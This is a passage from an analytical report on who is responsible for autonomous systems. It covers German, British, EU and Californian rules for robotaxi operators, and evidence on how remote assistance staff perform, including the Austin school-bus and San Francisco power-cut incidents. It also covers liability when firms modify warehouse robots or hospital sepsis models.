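German law sets out much of this work. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Gesetze im Internet, 1909), the country's road traffic act, has covered driverless vehicles in approved areas since a 2021 amendment. It divides the duties among the manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a "technical supervisor". The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle on its own account, so a robotaxi's keeper would normally be its operator.

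The keeper must maintain the systems that the car needs for driving itself, and ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks. Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance with the details, sets the timetable:

| When | What the keeper must arrange |
|---|---|
| Every day before service | A test drive, then checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and other safety systems |
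| Every 90 days | A full inspection according to the manufacturer's manual, with a written report |
| Every six months | The official roadworthiness inspection, which most private cars in Germany need only every two years |

The people responsible for this work need a master mechanic's certificate, or an engineering or technician's qualification with at least three years in the motor trade. They must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle.

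The technical supervisor is a natural person who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, the manufacturer's training, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle with no more than three penalty points. The supervisor may use helpers who have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain these helpers at least once a year, in a course that ends with a practical test including simulated breakdowns.

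The law does not require the supervisor to watch each car continuously. When a car makes a fallback stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. Before letting the car continue, the supervisor has to investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, a human has to drive the car until the defect is fixed. If the stopped car endangers traffic, the operator has to remove it immediately, and the stop is investigated afterwards using the stored data.

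Bitkom accepts the general approach but wants many of these rules relaxed. It calls the fixed 90-day inspection disproportionate because the cars continuously monitor their own software and sensors. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a car may fail to detect a fault in the sensor it uses for checking. At the 1,000 miles a week that Waymo's cars averaged in late 2025, a robotaxi would also cover nearly 13,000 miles between inspections, about as far as a private American car goes in a year.

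The objection to the daily test drive is stronger. If the drive and checks take 20 minutes per car, a fleet of 500 needs 167 hours every morning, or about 21 full shifts. An automated self-test could replace the drive where the manufacturer can show that it finds the same faults. Staff could then spend the time on what the car cannot check.

Bitkom also wants a company to be able to act as technical supervisor, with different employees handling passengers, vehicles and emergencies. An employee who calms frightened passengers should not need an engineering degree. A company can also hire more staff as the fleet grows, while an individual supervisor may not have the budget to do so. But a named person knows that the duty to act is theirs, whereas everyone in a large organisation may assume that someone else has already acted. Germany could license the company and still require it to name the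 person on duty.

Nobody yet knows how well the German scheme works at scale. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report from the German parliament's research service, found that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit for this level of automation in April 2026, and that driverless technology was in use only in trials. According to the report, the keeper remains liable for injuries without proof of fault, as with any car, but the limit for personal injury doubles to €10 million. The law presumes that a human driver was at fault unless the driver can show otherwise, but someone seeking damages from a technical supervisor has to prove negligence.

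### Britain licenses two companies

The UK separates responsibility for driving from responsibility for the journey. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the developer or carmaker, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator. The Act says the licensing rules should aim to give that operator "general responsibility" for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

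If a car turns across a cyclist's path, the regulator would look first to the self-driving entity. If the car breaks down on a level crossing and nobody responds, it would look to the operator. A car that stops on a tram line because of a dirty camera is a harder case, because the operator should have cleaned the camera and the self-driving entity should perhaps have made the car stop somewhere else. Such cases would be simpler if one company held both roles, which the Act allows, but the Act is also meant to work when two companies blame each other. The self-driving entity and the operator can each commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or falsifying it.

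Most of this is not yet in operation. *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the government's response, announced that regulations on permits for driverless passenger services were laid before Parliament on 23 April 2026. The Act's provisions on these permits came into force on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). A company can therefore apply to carry passengers before the rest of the system is ready. The authority has to consult the emergency services and the highway authorities likely to be affected before granting a permit.

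The operator licence is further behind. The Department for Transport's call for evidence on it, which also covered insurance, penalties and incident investigation, closed on 5 March (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). A separate consultation on the safety principles, which will guide how the government judges the fleet's performance over time, ended on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Highways News' *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the target for deployment under the Act. Britain has settled who should be responsible for a journey, but the Act leaves the operator's detailed duties, such as staffing or response times, to regulations.

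### What the AI Act asks of a hospital

The EU's AI Act uses the term "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, which for most purposes is the operator. Article 26 sets the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. Like the manufacturer's duties under the Act, these duties will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028 and do not directly cover road vehicles.

For example, a hospital that uses a high-risk diagnostic program will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. It must monitor how the program works and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the program as instructed may create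 a risk to health or safety, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities.

The duty to suspend use is the most important of these, because the hospital may notice trouble before the manufacturer does. But under Article 26, the hospital monitors the program on the basis of the provider's instructions. If staff are instructed to watch for error messages, and the program starts missing tumours on images from a new scanner without producing any, the hospital could follow the instructions and see nothing wrong. Better instructions would require the hospital to compare a sample of results with later diagnoses every month, and would specify what difference should lead it to stop using the program.

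### California writes to the manufacturer

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket, because California's rules for moving violations were written for cars with drivers. Since 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV.

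The notice is useful because it reports the violation both to the agency that can suspend the company's permit and to the company itself, which can correct the software. Unlike an ordinary ticket, it carries no fine. Austin's school-bus tickets reached the company that could correct the software only because Waymo was the registered owner of its cars. If a car-rental firm had owned the fleet, it could only have paid the fines and forwarded the complaints.

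California's approach of addressing the manufacturer suits a state whose best-known robotaxi firm is both manufacturer and operator. It works less well when a separate operator caused the violation, for instance by sending cars to wait in a bus lane, because the manufacturer would then need the operator's dispatch records to explain what happened.

The same law requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that police and firefighters can reach remote staff. Officials can also send an electronic order to keep out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in that time, so some could still enter the area, and the cars still need to recognise fire engines and rows of cones. Bitkom recommends California's protocol as a model for Germany, which it says has no specific rules on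 how emergency crews should deal with a driverless car or its supervisor.

### Is the operator's role shrinking?

The operator arguably has less to do once there is no driver, because driving accounts for most of the hours in a taxi business. For example, 500 taxis that each run 16 hours a day need 8,000 hours of driving. If a driverless fleet of the same size needs an hour of depot work per car each day and one remote worker for every 20 cars on the road, the total falls to 900 hours. The British and Californian rules also move responsibility for bad driving from whoever runs the car towards the company behind the software. Depot work may shrink too as self-tests improve.

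But hours are a poor measure of responsibility. In the same example, the remaining 900 hours include every decision about whether 500 cars are clean, correctly updated and fit to drive in the rain. A flawed procedure for calibrating cameras can put the same fault into every car that passes through the depot.

The legal duties are growing too. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless car has to employ engineers to investigate why it pulled over, which a taxi company has never had to do for its drivers. Whenever the car has a near miss or a supervisor intervenes, the keeper also has to store 13 kinds of data, including the car's position and software version, the weather, and any commands the car received from outside. So the claim is right about driving work and probably about the number of jobs, but wrong about what an operator has to know and organise.

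It could still come true for operators that are separate companies. In Dallas, Avis looks after the fleet, but Waymo still makes many of the decisions described here. The operator's role has grown there, but Waymo, as the manufacturer, carries out most of it.

### Information and authority

An operator can only carry out these duties if it knows what the manufacturer knows about the car. German law gives it some of this knowledge by requiring the manufacturer to hand over its safety concept and an operating manual with the vehicle, offer training, and equip the car so that the keeper can store the required data.

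These provisions fit a product that changes slowly. The yearly course for the supervisor's helpers must cover major changes to the vehicle, but a fleet that receives new software every four weeks gets 13 releases between courses. Before each release arrives, the operator needs a plain account of what it changes, including any situation in which the car may behave differently around staff or emergency crews.

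Operators also need to hear about faults in other fleets, because an operator with a small fleet learns little about rare faults from its own records. A town with 50 robotaxis, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would see a once-per-million-miles fault about once every 20 weeks and would probably treat it as a one-off. The manufacturer duties listed in the road traffic act do not include warning keepers about faults seen in other fleets, although general product safety law may require it when the danger is serious. An operator would be wise to have the contract require these warnings.

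A fallback stop is similarly hard to investigate. The supervisor has to judge whether the car needed to stop, but the stored data might show only that the perception software's confidence dropped. Finding out why could require the manufacturer's engineers and tools. If the engineers are slow to answer, the supervisor has to either leave the car blocking the road until they do or record the cause as unknown. Even staff who judge well under pressure would face this problem, because they would lack the information they need.

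People with the authority to stop a service may still be reluctant to use it. In Germany, a supervisor can switch off the driving function at any time, and any operator can keep its cars in the depot. But if the contract with the city penalises every cancelled trip, a manager will hesitate to suspend the service over a suspicion. The AI Act at least makes suspension a legal duty once a deployer has reason to see a risk, which the manager can cite to justify the decision.

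An operator may also want to restrict service without stopping it completely. If it knows an underpass is flooding, it would rather close one road than the whole town, and it might want lower speeds outside a school during a fair. It can do this only if the manufacturer has built in the controls. These should let the operator narrow the operating conditions but never widen them, so that a mistake prevents some trips but does not send cars where nobody has tested them. The manufacturer would still need to test the restrictions, because a badly drawn boundary can leave a line of cars stopped at its edge.

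## How well do people at a distance perform the tasks left to them?

Some decisions have to be made in traffic because they can't be planned at the depot. When a car's software cannot determine how to respond to a hand-painted detour sign or a van parked across its lane, a person at a screen hundreds of miles away has to help. Robotaxi companies present these people as an extra layer of safety. How much safety they add depends largely on the kind of task they are given.

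### Answering, driving and watching

In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a car that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a radio link. In passive supervision, the person watches the machine from a distance or from the driver's seat and has to notice when it stops working normally.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Passive supervision |
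|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Short bursts, when a request arrives | Continuous | Continuous, although almost nothing happens |
| Tolerable delay | Seconds, if the car is safe while it waits | A fraction of a second | Whatever the hazard allows, which may be very little |
| Knowledge of the scene | Enough to answer one question, starting from nothing | Everything a driver needs, from screens | Enough to see that the machine is about to make a mistake |

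Delay matters most in remote driving. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment with a small mobile robot in which people first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. At 25 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only advise, and five of the others gave similar answers. Tesla's staff, by contrast, may as a last resort take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it wrote that nobody has used the tool outside training.

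Remote staff also know less about the scene than a driver would. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that a remote person's awareness differs significantly from that of someone in the car. A driver who reaches a confusing junction has been watching the street for several minutes, but a remote assistant joins only at that point and has to work out from camera images where the car is, what is moving and what will happen next.

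### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

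Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer. Seeing other drivers go past may have led the agent to think the bus was not loading, but that is a guess. The wording of the question could also have contributed, because it asked two things at once, and "No" could mean either that this was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

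*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, but the unlicensed staff the senator is worried about are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered, since nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the bus's signals had just changed.

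In September 2026 the NTSB still labelled its account preliminary. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, the agency is also investigating another case, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin bus on 25 March.

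### How asking can add an error

The Waymo car had acted correctly before it requested help, and it would have broken no law by waiting for the bus to leave.

Suppose cars send 1,000 such questions about buses whose signals really are active, and would wrongly have driven on in 20 of those cases without help. If remote staff answer wrongly 1% of the time, regardless of what the software would have done, they prevent about 20 mistakes and introduce about 10. If they are wrong 3% of the time, they prevent about 19 and introduce about 29. Asking improves safety only if the person is more accurate than the software on the questions the cars send. Waymo's letter says that its cars may ask even when they could confidently proceed, and in those cases a person has the fewest mistakes to correct.

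All seven companies say that their cars can ignore dangerous advice. This is believable for some kinds of advice. If a cyclist rides into a path that an agent has suggested, the car's own sensors can detect the cyclist, and Waymo has published a video of a car waiting in that situation. But if a car requests help because its software is unsure whether a bus's signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. Markey's office says the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance. This is fair for answers about facts, but the incident is much weaker evidence about suggested paths.

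### Who is on duty

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, although some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo treats its official ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential.

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence, good English and training in American road rules. A more experienced team in the United States handles collisions and calls from the police. In one case reported by the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, and later directed the car to the kerb. The student had minor injuries.

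| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Training and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | New certification every six months; typical shifts of nine hours |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Classroom and driving instruction; 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | Extra training for new tools and areas |
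| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | A ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Qualification programme; fatigue management |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |

No company told Markey how often its staff help. Waymo says the number of requests would be misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. It could avoid this problem by publishing the number of answers its cars actually used, which would be more informative. Waymo also scores its agents on correctness, so it presumably has an estimate of how often they are wrong, but it has not published one.

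### The San Francisco power cut

A company with enough remote staff for an ordinary day can have far too few when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights along major streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a cautious rule from the company's early days sometimes required them to request confirmation from a person.

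Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The company also admits that a sharp rise in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was also overloaded, and city officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

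A simplified example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. If 3,000 cars each need help once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average, and a staff of 70 is plenty. If the lights go out and 1,500 cars need help after every five minutes of driving, all 70 agents working nonstop can answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 1,500/140 = 10.7 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 5.7. At any moment about 800 cars are waiting, many of them in the road.

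The real queue was probably worse in one respect, because stalled robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" and did not appear to come from a software fault in the cars. He is right that Waymo should have planned for a citywide outage. But Waymo also designed the rule that made the cars ask for human checks, and its main remedy changes that design. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks, so safety at those junctions depends more on the software.

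In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, says the outage shows the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. At a hearing in March, Waymo would not tell the city its staffing ratio or when it would have more capacity. This supports her point, because San Francisco cannot plan for the next outage without knowing how many cars the remote staff can handle.

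### What experiments have measured

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested 34 people whose qualifications met Germany's rules for technical supervisors. Each sat at seven screens and helped a simulated shuttle in three situations. In one, the software had trouble with a puddle that reflected nearby buildings, and the participant only had to confirm that the shuttle could go on. In another, the participant plotted a way round a parked vehicle, and in the third, the participant chose a new route because a road was closed.

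Participants took six to eight seconds on average to accept a request. They then needed about half a minute to deal with the puddle and 45 to 54 seconds for each of the other two tasks. The argument over milliseconds therefore seems rather misplaced, since a network delay of a quarter of a second adds less than 1% to a 30-second response. The street can change much more during those 30 seconds than during the network delay, so the car has to check the scene again before it acts.

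To make the work harder in some trials, the researchers had participants listen to a series of digits and compare each with an earlier one. People accepted requests just as quickly, but they took about seven seconds longer to complete a task when they compared each digit with the one two places back rather than the one just before it. They also rated their own grasp of the situation lower. Schrank's group suggests giving other duties, such as talking to passengers, to different staff.

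Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, studied how people handle several requests at once. Twenty-three participants with no experience of remote control guided one to four simulated cars through motorway roadworks within two minutes. Depending on the trial, they chose among paths the car proposed, placed points on the road for it to follow, or drew the whole path with a mouse.

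Participants ran out of time on more requests when more arrived together. Their workload rating rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. Drawing the path was the worst method, especially with four cars. Choosing a proposed path was the easiest and kept the cars closest to the middle of their lanes.

Both studies used simulators and mostly people in their twenties, in sessions of no more than a few hours, so they provide little evidence about how someone performs in the ninth hour of a night shift. Neither study measured how often participants made a wrong decision, which was the error that mattered in Austin. Colley's group counted unfinished requests instead. Studies of remote driving measure error more directly. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), for instance, 18 people drove full-sized vehicles from a distance while researchers counted collisions and measured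 how far from a line the vehicles stopped. The equivalent for remote assistance would be the share of wrong answers by question type and hour of the shift.

### The hardest and rarest tasks

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and their control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tend to be the hardest. People also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But they lose the skill to take over because they rarely practise, and even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour without missing things. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their staff get the least practice.

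Remote assistance avoids part of this problem. Waymo's agents, for example, answer a stream of short questions rather than monitoring a car that is driving well. But the rest of Bainbridge's argument still applies, because as the software takes over routine requests, the ones left for staff are stranger. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, because its cars have become better at getting round them. If one request in 10,000 involves a school bus in an unusual position, an agent who answers 200 requests a shift sees such a case about once every 50 shifts.

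Simulators help, and Waymo trains its agents with recordings of real events. But Bainbridge also recognized that simulators can't reproduce faults no one has anticipated.

Passive supervision is the task that suits people least. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash.

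In 2019, the NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Managers could have caught drivers using phones by checking recordings from cameras in the cars, but they rarely did.

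Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken a company rule against using phones, so it was not unreasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had put one person alone in a car that drove itself for hours and relied on her to notice a rare failure within seconds. Some drivers were bound to lose concentration, even if most followed the phone rule.

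Remote assistants could end up in a similar position. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may be sensible if the agent was careless, but if the question was ambiguous or the image was poor, the next agent is likely to make the same mistake.

### Making remote help reliable

These failures come largely from particular designs, and better ones are available. Colley's results show that the form of a request affects how well people handle it. For a school bus, the screen could show separate questions about whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. The agent would then report what is visible, and the software would apply the traffic law.

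A second check could catch some of the remaining errors. Suppose two agents each wrongly report that the signals are off 1% of the time, and the car may pass only if both report them off. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. But both look at the same images, and if half of each agent's errors come from glare that would mislead anyone, both are wrong in at least one case in 200. So the second check should use different evidence where possible, such as another camera angle or a few more seconds of video. A second check roughly doubles the work, so a company would probably keep it for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone. Waymo and Tesla already review samples of past sessions, which helps with training but can't prevent errors in the sessions reviewed.

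A company could also measure errors directly by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If agents completed 3,000 such tests without a mistake, the company could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that they are wrong less than 0.1% of the time on that kind of question. The tests would also give agents practice with rare cases.

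Refusal by default means the car takes the cautious option unless it has good evidence for doing otherwise. Aurora's trucks, for example, are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers. In Austin, such a rule could have kept the car behind the stop line until its own cameras showed the arms folding in, whatever the agent said, and the car would have had a short wait.

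The same rule would have made the disruption during the San Francisco power cut worse, because a car that waits at a dark junction for a definite answer blocks everyone behind it. The cautious option therefore has to depend on where the car is. A car next to a school bus should stay put, but one at a dark junction may do better to treat it as a four-way stop, cross, and then park in a side street.

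A company also has to match the number of cars on the road to the number of people who can help them. Zoox says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when those staff are too busy. In the power cut example, 70 agents could keep up with about 770 cars, so the company would have to take roughly half of the 1,500 cars off the streets soon after the power failed.

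## Who is responsible when another firm integrates, modifies or stops supporting the system?

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could change the software, the staffing and the number of cars on the road, because it controls all three. In a warehouse or a hospital, different firms usually control these. The manufacturer knows how it trained the model and where the model performs badly. The integrator knows the building and the settings it chose, and the operator sees what happens each day. Each can do its own job well and still miss a danger that it could recognise only with the others' knowledge. The European Commission's *Bericht über die Auswirkungen künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), a report on safety and liability, already pointed to the many firms behind one AI product and to the updates that follow its sale.

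### Three changes in one warehouse

Suppose a mobile robot carries crates between shelves. A laser scanner near the floor stops it when someone's legs are in the way. A camera with a learned detector looks for people the scanner can miss, such as someone on a step stool leaning into the aisle. When the robot is new, the detector recognises such a person from 4 metres away, and the robot travels at 1.2 metres per second.

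The robot needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop, where v is its speed, t is its reaction time and a is its braking deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, it stops in 1.08 metres, so there is plenty of room.

Over the next year, three things change. The operator fits dimmer lamps to save energy, which shortens the detection distance by 30%. The manufacturer retrains the detector to recognise forklifts better, but the new version detects leaning people at a distance 25% shorter than before. The integrator raises the speed limit to 2 metres per second, which lengthens the stopping distance to 2.33 metres.

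With any two of these changes, the robot can still stop in time. With all three, it detects the person at 2.1 metres (4 × 0.7 × 0.75) and hits them at about 0.8 metres per second.

| Change | Who can notice the risk | Who can correct it | Who is legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer lamps | The operator, if it knows that the detector needs light; the manufacturer, if it receives the robot's data | The operator, with better lamps; the integrator, with a lower speed | The operator, as employer; possibly the manufacturer, if its instructions gave no minimum light level |
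| Retrained detector | The manufacturer, in tests; warehouse staff, who may see the robot brake late | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Higher speed limit | The integrator, by recalculating the stopping distance | The integrator or the operator | The integrator, who may become the legal manufacturer; the operator, as employer |

The operator appears in the last column even when the integrator made the change, because EU workplace law makes employers responsible for the safety of equipment their staff use. The manufacturer may share the blame for the lamps because a machine has to be safe in conditions its maker could reasonably foresee, and warehouses do change their lighting.

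*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes combining the firms' knowledge by having each firm write its own safety case. The component supplier makes claims about the component, the manufacturer about the robot's intended use, and the operating company about how it actually uses the robot. Each case lists its assumptions, and the next firm has to show that they hold. For example, an infrared camera detects a worker only if body heat shows through the worker's clothing, so the supplier's assumption may become a rule about what people wear.

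In the warehouse, the manufacturer might promise detection at 2.5 metres as long as the light stays at or above a stated level. The operator could then check that level before buying lamps, and the integrator could compare the 2.5 metres with the new stopping distance. The manufacturer would also have to withdraw the promise if a retrained detector no longer met it.

This method would catch the collision in the example, but only because someone wrote down the right assumption. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that software that adapts to its situation depends on many implicit assumptions, and that finding them all is difficult. They discussed the proposal in a workshop with industry experts and accident insurers, which is some evidence that it is practical, but not that it prevents accidents.

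### What hospitals measured

The same problem has been measured in hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This software uses machine learning but is not autonomous. It calculates a risk score from a patient's records, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do.

Epic, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic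 had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The study also covered only one hospital system and used its own definition of sepsis. But if the model needs local tuning, a hospital cannot rely on the manufacturer's figures until it has tested the model on its own patients.

The patients can then change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at 24 American hospitals and found that the daily number rose by 43% as the pandemic arrived, while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The researchers did not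 check whether the alerts were correct, and some of the extra ones may have been, since many Covid patients were gravely ill.

The hospital noticed the problem and could stop the alert, but it couldn't redesign the model. Epic could, and in 2022 it released a revised version and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

More recent evidence suggests that many hospitals check models locally, but many do not. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. But a single check before launch would not have caught the change in April 2020.

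Hospitals can also measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across all predictions made during a stay, but 62% of the time across those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests or antibiotics, those orders enter the record and make sepsis much easier for the model to predict. A hospital that monitors the higher figure could believe that its alert gives early warning when it mostly confirms what staff already suspect.

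### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

A firm that changes a machine enough can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. For machines sold in Europe, this rule is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Machines put on the EU market before then must comply with a 2006 directive instead, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains.

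The regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in service that meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. The hazard or risk requires either guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

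Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine and must assess it, document it and declare that it meets the rules. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

If the robot's manual allows 2 metres per second, the manufacturer planned for that speed, and the integrator does not become the manufacturer by selecting it. If the manual sets a limit of 1.2 metres per second, and the higher speed requires a second scanner connected to the safety controller, the change is a substantial modification. This is true even if the integrator leaves out the scanner, because the test is what the risk requires.

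The case is harder if the integrator only needs to enlarge the zone that the existing scanner monitors. This changes the safety settings but arguably adds no protective device, so the integrator could have increased the risk without becoming the manufacturer. The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who raised the speed could therefore become the manufacturer in a case where an integrator making the same change would not.

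The lamps are not part of the machine, so the rule does not cover them. They increase the risk as much as many software changes do, but only workplace law requires anyone to reassess that risk.

### The AI Act's version of the rule

The "provider" of a high-risk AI system is usually its manufacturer. Under the AI Act's current rule, another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk (*Article 25*, on the EU's official AI Act Service Desk site).

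The original provider then loses that status for the system in question, but it has to help the new provider. Since amendments in July 2026, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This directly addresses the division of knowledge between the two providers. However, the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

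Article 25 of the AI Act no longer covers the warehouse robot, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of most of the Act. The regulation also directs the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN, says the proposal was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

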